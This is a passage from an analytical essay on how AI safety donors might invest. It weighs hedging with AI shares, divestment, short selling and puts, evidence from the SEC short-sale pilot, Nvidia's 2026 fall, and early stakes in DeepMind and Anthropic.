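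The argument came up in a forum exchange about the estimate, mentioned earlier, that an AI portfolio could give safety donors a benefit worth two percentage points a year. That estimate assumed the AI portfolio would grow almost as fast as the market. A critic replied that a market compounding at 5% with 15% volatility has an average yearly return of 6.1%, while an AI portfolio with the same average return and 30% volatility compounds at only 1.6%. This change turned the two-point benefit into a loss of 1.1 points. The critic was only about 60% confident in the calculation, and added that hedging would be worth 24 points a year, even after the drag, if money were 100 times as useful when AI came soon, instead of ten times.

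The person who made the estimate replied that a donor could offset the extra risk by owning fewer shares overall. The critic then built a spreadsheet to find the best mix. It gave 8.2% in AI shares and 91.8% in the global market, but the critic warned that the inputs were fairly arbitrary.

Volatility drag lowers the typical result but leaves the average unchanged. If $100 is equally likely to rise or fall by 30% each year, after two years it will be worth $169, $91, $91 or $49 with equal probability, and the average is still $100. A small donor should care about the average, so drag is no reason for her to avoid AI shares. Drag does matter to a large foundation, and to a group of donors who all own the same shares, because their spending has diminishing returns.

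### Hedging and beating the market

Many safety donors buy AI shares because they think other investors underestimate how fast AI will improve and so price the shares too low. This argument is separate from hedging. A hedger doesn't need the shares to be underpriced, and someone who thinks they are would buy them whatever she planned to do with the profits. One reader of Dickens's second essay complained that people often conflate the two arguments, and Dickens agreed that he had dealt only with hedging.

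The two buyers also want to sell at different times. The hedger holds until safety money becomes more valuable, while the profit-seeker sells once other investors share her view. The same reader thought other investors could come to share it long before AI dramatically affected the economy.

A belief that AI shares will beat the market could easily outweigh everything else in Dickens's model. With a correlation of 0.2 and a volatility of 10% for AI progress, both poor conditions for hedging, AI shares need to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year to be a better investment than the global market portfolio. They would need to beat it by ten points to be a better investment than the factor portfolio, or by three if conditions for hedging were good.

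Dickens had no firm view on whether to expect such a return. Fast-growing companies as a group have done worse than the market, although the very best shares are nearly always among them. AI companies were already expensive in 2022, and some professional investors were as optimistic about the technology as any safety donor. A donor also benefits only if the profits go to companies whose shares she can buy. If AI makes the whole economy richer but competition keeps its developers' profits low, a global index fund might gain more than an AI basket.

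He once tried to work out a portfolio from these considerations. He gave a 35% chance that AI would take off slowly enough for donors to spend most of their profits, and assumed that listed companies would lead it. The resulting portfolio held the largest technology companies at only about one percentage point above their normal weight.

### What has changed since 2022

Dickens's market data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The correlation of 0.17 comes from only about 13 yearly observations, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. He warned that such figures were unstable. When he started the data in 2012 instead of 2008, the correlation between the S&P 500 and AI progress became negative.

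He was also writing when AI was a small part of Google's business and had little effect on its share price. Now that Alphabet is selling tens of billions of dollars of new shares to pay for AI, its price probably follows the technology more closely. A basket of such companies might have a correlation well above 0.17, which would strengthen the case for hedging.

But index funds have changed in the same direction. By mid-2025, the ten largest American companies made up more than a third of the market's value (CFA Institute, *Top 10 Most Read Blogs from Q2*, 2025). The S&P 500 rose by 16% that year, and *Ray Dalio says AI is in ‘the early stages of a bubble’* (Bove, 2026) attributes much of the rise to technology shares. Neither figure shows exactly how much of an index fund is in AI, but Dickens's assumption that a donor who owns one starts with almost no hedge no longer holds. She is also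 less diversified than she may think. To get the kind of portfolio he recommended, she might have to move money from American shares into foreign shares and bonds.

AGI may also arrive sooner than the 22 years in his Metaculus forecast. An extra four percentage points of return a year would leave a donor with more than twice as much money after 22 years as she would otherwise have, but only about 20% more after five. If she expects to spend everything within five years, borrowing to enlarge a diversified portfolio gains her much less, and a single crash could wipe that out.

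Dickens's priorities have changed since then too. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he shifted from animal welfare towards AI risk. He had also come to doubt that alignment research would succeed in time, and now favored advocacy for government rules to pause or slow AI development. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he still considered policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research. A donor with an ordinary portfolio can make changes like these without replacing a hedge chosen for her old cause. Dickens's model also doesn't cover advocacy, because its urn of ideas describes research. A campaign for regulation may depend more on elections and public opinion, and a dollar given to it could do the most good in a year when AI progress is ordinary.

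## The case for not owning AI companies

Some donors refuse to own AI companies because they think selling the shares slows the companies down a little. Others worry that owning them would bias their judgement about AI, and still others think it is wrong to profit from a danger to everyone else. Any of these reasons could be sound even if the other two are not.

### Why the first dollar is nearly free

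Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Analyzing divestment* (2019) that a small amount of divestment costs the investor almost nothing and still reduces what the company does. He disagreed with the many effective altruists who thought selling shares couldn't slow a company down because someone else would buy them. He explained his reasoning in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019).

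Whoever buys the shares then has more of their wealth in that industry, so a bad year for it will hurt them more. They want a slightly higher return for the extra risk, so they will only pay a slightly lower price. Lending works in much the same way. If a company wants to borrow a dollar, a short seller can in effect take that dollar from the lender by promising the same repayments. The company must then find another lender, who will be slightly less willing.

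The cost to the seller follows from a standard approximation. Score a portfolio as its expected return minus half of the investor's risk aversion times the portfolio's variance, which is its volatility squared. Suppose a donor has the portfolio with the highest score, and moves a fraction d of her wealth from AI shares into other assets. To begin with, her expected return and her risk both change in proportion to d, and the two changes cancel. If they didn't, she could have improved her score by moving money one way or the other, so she wouldn't have had the best portfolio. The remaining loss is

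½ × γ × σ² × d².

Here γ is her risk aversion and σ is the volatility of the difference in returns between what she sells and what she buys. Doubling the shift quadruples the cost but only doubles any effect on AI companies. *Marginal Competition* similarly proves that a firm charging slightly less than its most profitable price loses almost no profit, while its customers gain in proportion to the cut.

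Suppose a donor has $1 million and a risk aversion of 2, σ is 25%, and each dollar she moves reduces AI companies' spending by one cent a year. The one-cent figure is invented for the example.

| Wealth moved | Cost to her per year | Cut in AI spending per year | Cut per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6 | $100 | $16 |
| 5% | $156 | $500 | $3.20 |
| 10% | $625 | $1,000 | $1.60 |
| 20% | $2,500 | $2,000 | $0.80 |

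If a dollar of AI spending does as much harm as a dollar of safety money does good, she should move 8% of her wealth. She then gives up $400 a year to prevent $800 of AI spending, for a net gain worth $400. If each dollar she moves cuts AI spending by only a tenth of a cent, she should move 0.8%, and the net gain is $4. An effect one tenth as large therefore produces one hundredth of the gain. Moving the first dollar does more good than it costs in both cases, but in the second the total gain is too small to justify an afternoon of her time. The true effect could well be tiny. Stanford GSB's *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* reports an estimate that ethical divestment had raised the target companies' cost of capital by 0.0035 percentage points.

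Christiano pointed out that the ratio of benefit to cost doesn't depend on how readily other investors buy the shares a donor sells. If AI shares moved almost exactly with the rest of the market, others would buy whatever she sold, and the price would barely change. But she would also lose almost nothing by selling, because other shares would give her nearly the same returns. Both the effect on the price and the cost to the donor grow with the risk that is specific to AI shares.

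Fees don't cancel out like this. Wiblin mentioned a Vanguard fund that charged about 0.074% a year, and Christiano said that paying 0.1% for the same fund without the harmful companies would be "no good". On $1 million the difference is $260 a year, more than the $156 that a 5% shift costs. Christiano preferred a separate fund that would short the worst companies and buy similar ones to offset the risk. An investor could put 0.1% or 1% of her money into it and leave the rest invested as it was. The fund would earn nothing on average, and he thought its total effect was "probably not that big".

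### Does it add up to much?

Hillebrandt, who proposed that safety donors hedge with technology shares, doubted that divestment moves share prices much, or that a lower price has much effect on a company that isn't selling shares. But he agreed that the first unit of divestment is free. His other replies apply even if divestment does move prices.

The advantage shrinks as the position grows, as the table shows. Setting up a fund costs money, and few people would want to invest in it, so a high ratio of benefit to cost might apply only to a very small sum. *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* (Davies and Van Wesep, 2015) adds that a successful campaign's effect on prices fades, because people who divest earn lower and riskier returns than people who don't and so own a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

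Hillebrandt also thought donations would do more good. Christiano had suggested an investor might sacrifice less than $1 to reduce a harmful company's output by more than $5. Hillebrandt thought this was too good to be true, because if it were, companies would short their competitors to damage them, but he assumed a ratio of ten to one for the sake of argument. The fossil fuel industry had revenue of about $10 trillion a year and emitted about 35 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, or one tonne for every $285. At ten to one, preventing a tonne would cost $28.50, and shutting down the industry would cost $1 trillion a year. He thought clean energy research would be a better use of the money.

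The comparison is even less favorable in AI. If each dollar a donor gives up cuts AI spending by ten dollars, giving up $1 million cuts it by $10 million, about 0.005% of what Alphabet alone planned to invest in 2026. The same $1 million could pay several safety researchers for a year.

By Roth Tran's reasoning, a donor who starts from the best ordinary portfolio loses almost nothing by buying slightly more AI shares as a mission hedge, just as she loses almost nothing by selling a few. Her choice should therefore depend on which small change does more good. On the illustrative figures in *When to diversify?*, a dollar of AI shares provides hedging worth 1.8 cents a year. If selling those shares would prevent one cent of AI spending, she should sell only if a dollar of that spending does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a dollar of safety funding does good.

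Christiano's examples were oil and poultry, and he didn't apply the argument to AI. He told Wiblin and Harris that faster AI progress was roughly neutral for alignment and would probably make people better off over the next hundred years. A donor who agrees with him has no reason to want AI companies to have less capital.

His poultry example might be more useful to her. An investor who cares about chickens can buy shares in the producer that treats them better and short the one that treats them worse. Most of the risk cancels out, because both stocks fall when the price of chicken does. A safety donor could do the same with a careful AI developer and a careless one, though she would have to know which is which. If the difference in their returns had a volatility of 15%, a 5% position would cost her about $56 a year per $1 million instead of $156.

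### Selling everything

The approximation applies to small moves away from an optimal portfolio. An employee with most of her wealth in her employer's shares can sell a large part of them and be better off, because her portfolio was too concentrated. But someone who thinks AI shares are badly underpriced, and already owns fewer than she would like, loses expected profit on every dollar of shares she sells, including the first.

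Selling all AI shares could be very expensive if AI transforms the economy. One participant in an online debate among effective altruists imagined that AI companies grow from 5% of a share index to 50%. If other companies' shares stay level, $100 in the index becomes $190, and $100 in AI companies alone becomes $1,900. A donor who owned no AI companies would still have $100, about 5% of what they would have had by investing only in AI companies.

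AI companies are now a much larger part of American indexes, so the same outcome would require less growth. If their share of an index rises from 30% to 50%, $100 in the index fund grows to about $140, $100 in AI shares grows to about $233, and $100 in the portfolio without them stays at $100. That is still a serious loss for a charity, but far less than 95%. A critic replied that the biggest gains might come only months before a catastrophe, or disappear when governments step in, so donors could never spend them.

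Owning no AI companies is also hard to define. One version of the S&P 500 leaves out every company classified as technology, including Microsoft and the chipmakers, but keeps Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. A donor can get closer to owning none with funds of smaller or foreign companies. The critic wanted safety donors to sell their AI shares, but he compared giving up broad index funds to a vegan refusing letters from a postman who eats meat, and thought it was going too far.

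### What owners want to believe

The critic worried more about conflicts of interest than about share prices. He mocked a donor who plans to sell her AI shares and give everything away, but not while the price is still rising. She expects both to be rich and to see dangerous AI arrive in the 2030s. She would support a pause in AI development if she thought one was possible and could first sell her shares for ten times as much.

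A donor who owns AI shares can have a large financial incentive to oppose safety laws. If a new law lowered AI share prices by 20%, a donor with $1 million in AI shares would lose $200,000. With the same sum in an index fund that is 30% AI companies, she would lose $60,000. Giving all her profits to charity doesn't remove the conflict, because she still wants to have more to give. She would also still care about the share price if she put the shares in a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity, or transferred them to a nonprofit, as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz did with his Anthropic stake, though she could no longer enrich herself.

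Owning shares in AI companies could bias an investor's timelines in either direction. If she wants to hold the shares for another ten years, she has a reason to hope that dangerous AI is far off. But if she bought them because she expected fast progress, she won't want to admit that she was wrong. The bias towards selling late and against strict regulation is easier to predict, since both a sale and a strict law could cost her future gains.

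It's harder to show that these incentives change what people do. In AI safety, much of the evidence comes from people who have the conflict themselves. One Anthropic employee wrote that his shares add little to his bias. He reasoned that his colleagues have pledged far more money than he has to causes he supports, so even if he owned nothing, he would have about 99% of the same charitable reason to want the company to succeed. He also said he argues inside the company for measures that would cost it money. A grantmaker married to Anthropic's president wrote that he would have the world pause AI development if it were up to him. He believed that if his advocacy had any effect, almost all of it would reduce the value of the shares he is exposed to, though he didn't expect this to reassure everyone.

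These statements are some evidence that owners can hold views that would cost them money. But they don't show what these owners would think if they had never owned the shares, and people may not notice their own bias. A better test would be to compare donors' forecasts and grants before and after they bought or sold shares.

The employee's argument also implies that selling has limited effect. If a donor's friends, employer and favorite charities all depend on AI wealth, she will still have reasons to want AI shares to rise after selling her own. Charities may avoid calling for a pause because they don't want to annoy their funders, whether or not any one saver sells. She can make her own decision depend less on how she feels at the time by writing down in advance a date or price at which she will sell.

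### Complicity and credibility

The same critic compared safety donors who own AI companies to climate donors who own oil companies, and thought both sounded ridiculous. The objection is partly moral. An AI company may profit by exposing people to a danger they never agreed to, and a shareholder takes part of those profits even if her purchase didn't affect the share price and the company never received her money.

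The comparison with oil won't persuade someone who accepts mission hedging, because on that view a climate foundation may have good reason to own oil shares. The industries also differ, because each barrel of oil burned does roughly predictable damage, while an AI model might do great harm or help prevent it, depending on how its developer builds and uses it. A donor who thinks a particular developer makes the world safer has no reason to feel complicit if she owns its shares. But if she thinks the whole industry is taking an unacceptable risk with everyone's lives, her position is worse than the oil investor's, because the possible harm is much greater.

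A donor who sees nothing wrong with owning AI shares may still have to defend the investment in public. A safety group that takes money from AI shareholders can expect news stories like those about the Gates Foundation's oil shares. Even if the group's advice is sound, people may suspect that it is protecting its donors' wealth when it opposes a strict law. If it supports a law that hurts one developer more than another, they may ask which developer its donors have invested in.

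Besides avoiding embarrassment, selling in public might damage AI companies' reputations. According to *Why Divest?* (Carlson, Fisher and Lazrak, 2023), about 1,500 institutions with $40 trillion in assets had committed to divesting from fossil fuels by March 2022. Many activists accept that divestment has little effect on the companies' cost of capital, and hope instead to damage the industry's reputation and build a movement. In a review of the evidence for Animal Ask, a group that advises animal charities, Max Carpendale found that companies with a bad reputation have trouble hiring talented people and keeping contracts, and that new laws have often followed large divestment campaigns.

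But those laws might have passed anyway, since divestment spreads most widely once much of the public already agrees with it. Carpendale concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify animal charities putting many resources into divestment campaigns, partly because their existing campaigns could damage the industry's reputation just as well and had stronger direct effects. An AI safety group could likewise campaign for a law without first persuading universities to sell their Nvidia shares. And a private saver who sells without telling anyone has no effect on public opinion.

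Investors who sell also give up their votes as shareholders. Trellis' *Why divestment doesn’t work and just won’t die* quotes a portfolio manager who warns that divestment leaves oil companies with owners who are at best indifferent to the climate. This matters mainly to investors with enough shares to influence the company.

### The small holder's reply

A small investor may be able to justify owning AI shares by donating the extra returns to AI safety. Suppose she owns $20,000 of shares, and they earn four percentage points a year more than what she would otherwise hold. That gives her an extra $800 a year to donate. If each dollar of shares adds one cent a year to AI companies' spending, her holding adds $200 a year. She then does more good than harm unless a dollar of that spending does over four times as much harm as a dollar of safety donations does good. If the true effect is much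 smaller than a cent, the case for keeping the shares is much stronger.

This comparison holds even if thousands of other people do the same. A thousand such donors would give $800,000 a year and add $200,000 to AI spending, which is the same ratio. The comparison would change much only if their extra giving were enough to fully fund the best safety projects.

The reply depends on the $800. If AI shares do no better than her alternative, and don't pay out when money is more useful, she has nothing extra to give, and even a tiny harm outweighs the benefit. She also has to donate the money eventually. A donor who keeps waiting for a higher price may still be holding the shares when they fall by half.

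Her job could matter far more than the size of her holding. Suppose she directs $10 million a year in safety grants, and owning the shares makes her choices just 1% worse. That would waste $100,000 a year, or 125 times her $800. The same concern applies to someone who writes AI laws or decides whether a model is safe to release. People in such jobs have a strong reason to sell even if they are fairly sure that the shares don't influence them, while a nurse who gives to AI safety from her savings has much less reason to.

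The reply also doesn't answer someone who thinks profiting from the danger is wrong in itself. A donor who believes an AI company is risking other people's lives may think she needs those people's permission to take a share of the profits, and that she can't get it by promising to spend the money well.

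## The case for betting against AI shares

A donor who objects to AI companies can sell every AI share she owns. If she thinks the shares are overpriced, she can go further and short them.

Investors disagree about what AI companies are worth. Optimists buy the shares and pessimists stay away, so the optimists set the price. If they are too hopeful, the companies can raise money too cheaply and will build data centres that never earn back their cost. Short sellers add to the supply of shares, which lowers the price. The hypothetical company in the first section would build a data centre earning 4.5% a year when its shares cost $125, but not when they cost $100. If $100 is the right price, short sellers who push the shares back down to $100 stop the project and make $25 a share. A donor who divests usually gives up some return, whereas a short seller who is right about the price makes money.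 If she is wrong about the price, she may still slow some projects down, but at a loss.

Most people who short AI companies do it only for the money. Michael Burry, famous for predicting the 2008 American housing crash, had more than 21% of his portfolio in short positions by August 2026, not counting puts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Buys NVDA Calls As A 'Hedge'*. He thought Nvidia would soon lose its monopoly power and the high profits it brought. In November, Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Doubles Down On Nasdaq 100 Puts* reported his complaint that standard accounting makes technology companies look more profitable than they are. Neither reason concerns safety, but if short selling does reduce AI development, his trades reduce it as much as a safety-minded donor's would.

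### How a short sale and a put work

Suppose a donor shorts 100 shares at $100 each. Her broker lends her the shares, she sells them for $10,000, and the broker holds that money as security along with $5,000 of her own. She pays a fee for the loan, perhaps 1% a year of the shares' current value, and reimburses the lender for any missed dividends.

Suppose the broker also requires the account to hold 130% of what it would cost to buy the shares back. With $15,000 in the account, she falls short once the price passes about $115. The broker then makes a margin call, a demand for more cash. If she can't pay, the broker uses her money to buy back the shares and she takes the loss. If the price triples to $300, the shares cost $30,000 to buy back and she has lost $20,000 on a $10,000 bet. To keep the position open that long, she would have needed to deposit $29,000 of her own. The most she could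 make is $10,000, if the company goes bankrupt.

She can therefore be right about the final price and still lose money. If the shares go from $100 to $300 and then crash to $60, a donor who ran out of cash at $150 gets nothing from the crash. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* raises this problem for anyone who plans to short the market and wait. People who shorted Nvidia in 2023 had lost $11.36 billion on paper by late August, according to Moneycontrol's *Nvidia short sellers lose $826 million as stock jumps after strong forecast*.

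A put limits the loss to what the buyer paid. Suppose the donor instead spends $300 on puts that let her sell 100 shares at $80 each a year from now. The table compares her profit with the short seller's, leaving out borrowing fees and assuming the short seller can meet every margin call.

| Share price after a year | Profit on the short sale | Profit on the puts |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | −$20,000 | −$300 |
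| $100 | $0 | −$300 |
| $85 | $1,500 | −$300 |
| $60 | $4,000 | $1,700 |
| $20 | $8,000 | $5,700 |

The puts expire worthless unless the price falls by more than a fifth within the year. In November 2026, Burry doubled his puts on the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, when it stood at about 27,000. Dagens PS's *Michael Burry dubblar insatsen mot Nasdaq* calculates that the index must fall to about 21,600 for the options to be worth anything when they expire in early 2027. He can sell them before then, and they may gain value much earlier if the index drops quickly. But if the crash comes in 2028, he will have to buy new ones in the meantime.

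### What happened when the SEC freed short sellers

The best evidence on whether short selling changes what companies build comes from a pilot programme under the SEC's Regulation SHO. Since 1938, the SEC's "uptick rule" had restricted short sales of a share while its price was falling. From May 2005 to July 2007, the SEC suspended this rule, and a similar one on the Nasdaq exchange, for a random selection of companies in the Russell 3000 index. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (2024) explains that about 2,000 other companies in the index kept at least some of the old restrictions and served as a control group. The SEC wanted to know how freer short selling affected trading, but because it chose the companies at random, economists could also look for effects on the companies themselves.

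Grullon, Michenaud and Weston (2015), in *The Real Effects of Short-Selling Constraints*, found that short selling rose and share prices fell at the pilot companies, compared with the control group. Rice Business' *Changing Short-Selling Rules Alters Both Stock Prices And Company Choices* reports that the pilot companies cut investment in fixed assets by 8–13% and sales of new shares by 19–34%. Small companies, fast-growing companies and those whose shares were most prone to overpricing responded most.

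Those are big cuts for a change in one trading rule. Earlier studies of the pilot had found more short selling but no fall in prices. Grullon and his co-authors found a fall by starting their data a month before the SEC picked the companies. Prices began to fall after the SEC chose the companies but before it published their names, which Grullon and his co-authors suggest had leaked. Their result depends on that leak, which is possible but which nobody has confirmed.

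Other economists doubt that the pilot had much effect. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* finds no evidence that it affected companies through the amount of short selling, share prices, or managers' fear of short sellers. The paper also repeats four recent studies of the pilot's indirect effects, using a sample closer to the real experiment, and finds minimal support for the original results.

In *Short-Sale Constraints and Corporate Investment*, Deng, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied China, Hong Kong, Norway, South Korea and Sweden instead of the pilot. Each greatly expanded short selling at a different time. Share prices then dropped, and companies invested less for at least five years. Investment fell more in these places than in nine countries that legalised short selling but where costs or other obstacles kept it impractical. This makes short selling a more likely cause than another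 reform made at the same time, although governments don't choose their reforms at random.

Newer American evidence supports the first step, that short selling lowers share prices. A rule now restricts short selling of any share that has fallen 10% in a day. *Are Short-selling Restrictions Effective?* (2023) compares shares just above and just below that threshold and finds that the restriction cuts short selling by 8% and raises the day's return by 0.35 percentage points. The shares kept the gain after the restriction ended.

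The American and foreign results differ on which companies respond. Grullon and his co-authors found the effect in small American companies, which would leave out Nvidia and Alphabet. Deng and colleagues found it mainly in large foreign companies, and those that had most often raised outside money cut investment the most. Alphabet, which is selling new shares to build data centres, fits the foreign pattern better than the American one. A large company that can fund its growth from its own sales fits neither pattern very well.

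The AI companies most like the small American ones are "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent out computing power. In late November 2026, the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds reached almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A company that has to borrow at that rate can't afford many new data centres. But professional short sellers have long bet against these companies. CNA's *Short sellers pocket $6 billion in profits as neoclouds slide* (2026) put short interest, the shares sold short and not yet bought back, at about 20–26% of the tradable shares of CoreWeave and four similar companies. Those positions were worth about $17 billion, so a donor's $10,000 would hardly matter. Even a correct short can take a long time to pay. In October, Nebius short sellers made $2.94 billion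 on paper but were still down $3.33 billion for the year.

Short selling that leads companies to build less might also lead them to take less care. *Capital market frictions and human capital investment* reports that injuries at work rose significantly at companies in the SEC pilot, especially in competitive industries and at companies short of money. The proposed explanation is that managers under pressure from short sellers neglected safety spending that didn't help performance. AI developers also compete fiercely, and the market may not reward them for an extra month of testing. But this study uses the same disputed experiment, and workplace accidents are very different from dangerous AI models. Deng and his co-authors also cite a 2015 study by Massa and others, which found that a greater threat of short selling encouraged companies to invest for the long term.

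### Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia's fall in the autumn of 2026 seems to be weak evidence that short selling can push down the price of a giant AI company. By 16 November its shares had dropped 35% from their peak on 6 October, and short sellers had made an estimated $24 billion on paper, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia short sellers reap US$24 billion as stock extends slide*. But only about 1.22% of Nvidia's tradable shares, worth $46 billion, were sold short. A year earlier, the median S&P 500 company had short interest of 2.4% of its market value, according to The Daily Upside's *Hedge Funds Start to Hedge Their AI Bets*.

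Plenty of bad news could explain the fall. Investors worried about the cost of building AI, American voters elected several candidates who wanted to slow the construction of data centres, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal. Many of the sellers were also existing shareholders rather than short sellers. Goldman Sachs data in NDTV Profit's *Hedge Funds Are Reversing Their AI Bets* show that hedge funds, which are private funds for large investors, sold AI shares they held 3.5 times as fast as they opened new short positions. Short sellers increased their bets against Nvidia as the fall sped up in early November, and may have made it a little worse.

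On 23 November, Nvidia reinstated Huang and its shares rose 31.5% in a day. Short sellers lost about $12 billion, which left them about $4 billion ahead for the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Shorts Lose $12B* (2026). Some small investors had bought funds designed to return three times the opposite of Nvidia's daily movement. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Bears Lost Up To 92% In A Single Day* reports that one of these funds lost 92%. The data firm ORTEX thought the shares rose mainly because of the announcement, since too few had been sold short for short sellers buying them back to explain the rise. Short sellers seem to have profited from Nvidia's fall much more than they caused it.

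A famous short seller can move a price by making his opinion public. When a filing in November 2025 showed that Burry's fund held puts on a million Nvidia shares and five million shares of the software company Palantir, Nvidia fell nearly 4% and Palantir more than 8%, according to ABP Live's *Michael Burry, Predictor Of 2008 Housing Crisis, Targets AI* (2025). A million shares was a tiny part of a company recently worth $5 trillion, so his reputation probably mattered more than his trades, and an unknown donor who bought the same puts would not move the price this way.

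### A crash as a political opening

Some campaigners hope for a crash because they think it would make AI companies easier to regulate. Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argues that executives running out of money would struggle to fight off restrictions, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste. He prefers a crash to waiting for an AI accident, because by then AI might be powerful enough to do great harm and its makers might still find political support. He wants donors to fund organizers outside AI safety, partly because people who had just seen AI disappoint would laugh at warnings about its power.

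His readers weren't sure that a crash would slow AI for long. One pointed out that developers can quickly cut spending on training, while existing data centres would remain and computing power would become cheap. Remmelt agreed, and worried that researchers who no longer had to produce chatbots for investors might use the cheap computing power to invent more efficient kinds of AI. Others thought Microsoft could rescue or absorb OpenAI, Amazon could rescue Anthropic, and Google had enough money to survive. But one reader described a spiral in which slow progress scares off investors, developers cut their budgets, and progress slows further. Remmelt thought a crash wouldn't be enough without an organized movement ready to use it.

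The political shift in the autumn of 2026 seems to have lowered share prices at least as much as falling prices contributed to the shift. Investors sold partly because they expected the newly elected politicians to regulate AI more strictly.

Remmelt's argument is a reason to have money when a crash comes. It doesn't require anyone to cause the crash, which no ordinary donor could do. He offered to pay $3,125 if there was no AI crash within a year, in return for $25,000 if there was, and planned to give any winnings to organizers working to restrict the weakened companies. The bet would break even if the chance of a crash was one in nine. He had guessed 40%, but without an exact definition of a crash, which he found hard to write. Puts avoid that problem because they pay according to a share price, and they don't require finding a stranger who has $25,000 and will keep his word.

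### Shorting against the hedge

In the earlier example, where a safety dollar did twice as much good if AI progress was fast, an ordinary fund scored 165. A short position with the same average return, paying $70 in the fast case and $150 in the slow one, would score only 145. To make up the difference, every $100 in the position would have to do 20 units of good by preventing AI spending. At the one cent per dollar assumed in the divestment example, $100 prevents $1 of spending. That $1 would have to do ten times as much harm as a safety dollar does good in the fast case.

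Even that comparison makes shorting look better than it is, because shares usually rise and short sellers lose money when they do. Suppose the donor keeps her fund and also shorts $100 of the AI basket. Before fees, she loses $50 in the fast case and gains $30 in the slow one. If the two cases are equally likely, the short helps only if a dollar does less than 60% as much good in the fast case as in the slow one. That could be true if, as Remmelt thinks, money will do the most good just after a crash.

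Even if she thinks the shares are overpriced, shorting them can reduce the good she expects to do. If she gives slow progress a 70% chance, she has a 70% chance of gaining $30 and a 30% chance of losing $50, so she expects to make $6. But if a dollar does twice as much good in the fast case, the expected loss of $15 matters as much as $30 would in the slow case, which outweighs the expected gain of $21.

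### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen asks in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) why people who expect an AI catastrophe don't short the market. He thinks people's bets reveal what they believe, and that market prices offer no support for predictions of doom. He isn't suggesting that shorting would slow AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he advises worried people to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only after a very large fall, and to keep the rest of their money in shares.

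He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to make the economy boom but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Short positions would lose money in the first case and be useless in the second. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, adds that people worried about AI safety start from the belief that AI will become enormously powerful, and that they mostly advised him to buy things like Nvidia. *The end times portfolio is long*, excerpted in Climateer Invest's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), uses a simple portfolio model to argue that a high chance of doom makes all future wealth less valuable, whatever it is invested in. This is a reason to spend more now, but it doesn't change the best mix of investments.

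Cowen replies that most catastrophes would come with warnings, and that prices would fall when other investors noticed them. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he points out that people who expect AI systems to take control before anyone starts to worry are already worried themselves, and asks why further evidence would convince nobody else. This is a good answer to anyone who expects several years of worsening accidents, but it is weaker if the warnings are also signs of commercial success, since a model whose capabilities frighten people may make its developer's shares rise. Strange Loop Canon at first agreed with Cowen but came to accept that a person who can't say what will happen or when has very little to bet on.

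Cowen also says that a buyer who pays for puts from her savings gives up no consumption if the world ends before they pay off. That may be true of someone saving for retirement, but a donor who spends $10,000 a year on puts has $10,000 less to give to AI safety, and a sudden catastrophe is one of the things she was trying to prevent.

His advice may suit a donor who owns AI shares as a hedge but worries that an accident could lead governments to restrict the whole industry. Suppose she has $100,000 in AI shares and pays $2,000 a year for puts that let her sell them at 30% below today's price. If the shares fall by 60%, the puts pay $30,000. Financially, the puts break even if the chance of such a fall is one in 15 each year. If a dollar spent on safety would do three times as much good after the accident as before it, they are worth buying if the chance is above one in 45.

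She would need to buy them while other investors are calm, because protection costs more once people are frightened. Reuters reported that the price of insurance against default by Alphabet, Oracle and CoreWeave had reached a record by late November 2026.

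## The case for buying influence or funding safety companies

A donor who shorts an AI company, or refuses to own it, has no say in what it does. Some safety-minded investors have instead bought stakes in AI developers while the companies were still small, hoping to influence them as they grew. Others fund start-ups that sell safety products and services, such as tools for inspecting AI models, tests for dangerous abilities, or security. Both kinds of investor usually buy new shares, so the company gets the money. Investing in a developer therefore does good overall only if the benefits of the investor's influence and profits outweigh the harm from the AI development she funds. The benefit of funding a safety company depends on whether it would have done the same work without her money.

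### Early stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic

The best-known investor in the first group is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, and he said his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care". Moskovitz also backed Anthropic early, as did Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later went to prison for fraud.

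| Investor and company | Investment | Known rights | What became of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, DeepMind | Second and third funding rounds; about 1% of the company | A seat on the board | Google bought DeepMind in 2014 |
| Tallinn, Anthropic | About $60 million from 2021 onwards | Declined a board seat | Worth about $15.6 billion at the IPO price |
| Moskovitz, Anthropic | Part of a $124 million round in 2021 | Not public | Moved to a nonprofit in 2025 |
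| FTX, Anthropic | $500 million in 2022 | No votes | Sold by the bankruptcy estate in 2024 |

Tallinn gave the details of his DeepMind stake in a forum thread, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, after someone implied that he had funded the lab from the start. He led Anthropic's 2021 round and joined another in 2022. Forbes estimates, as reported in CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, that he now owns about 1.15% of Anthropic, a stake worth 260 times what he paid. The IPO terms stop early shareholders from selling for several months.

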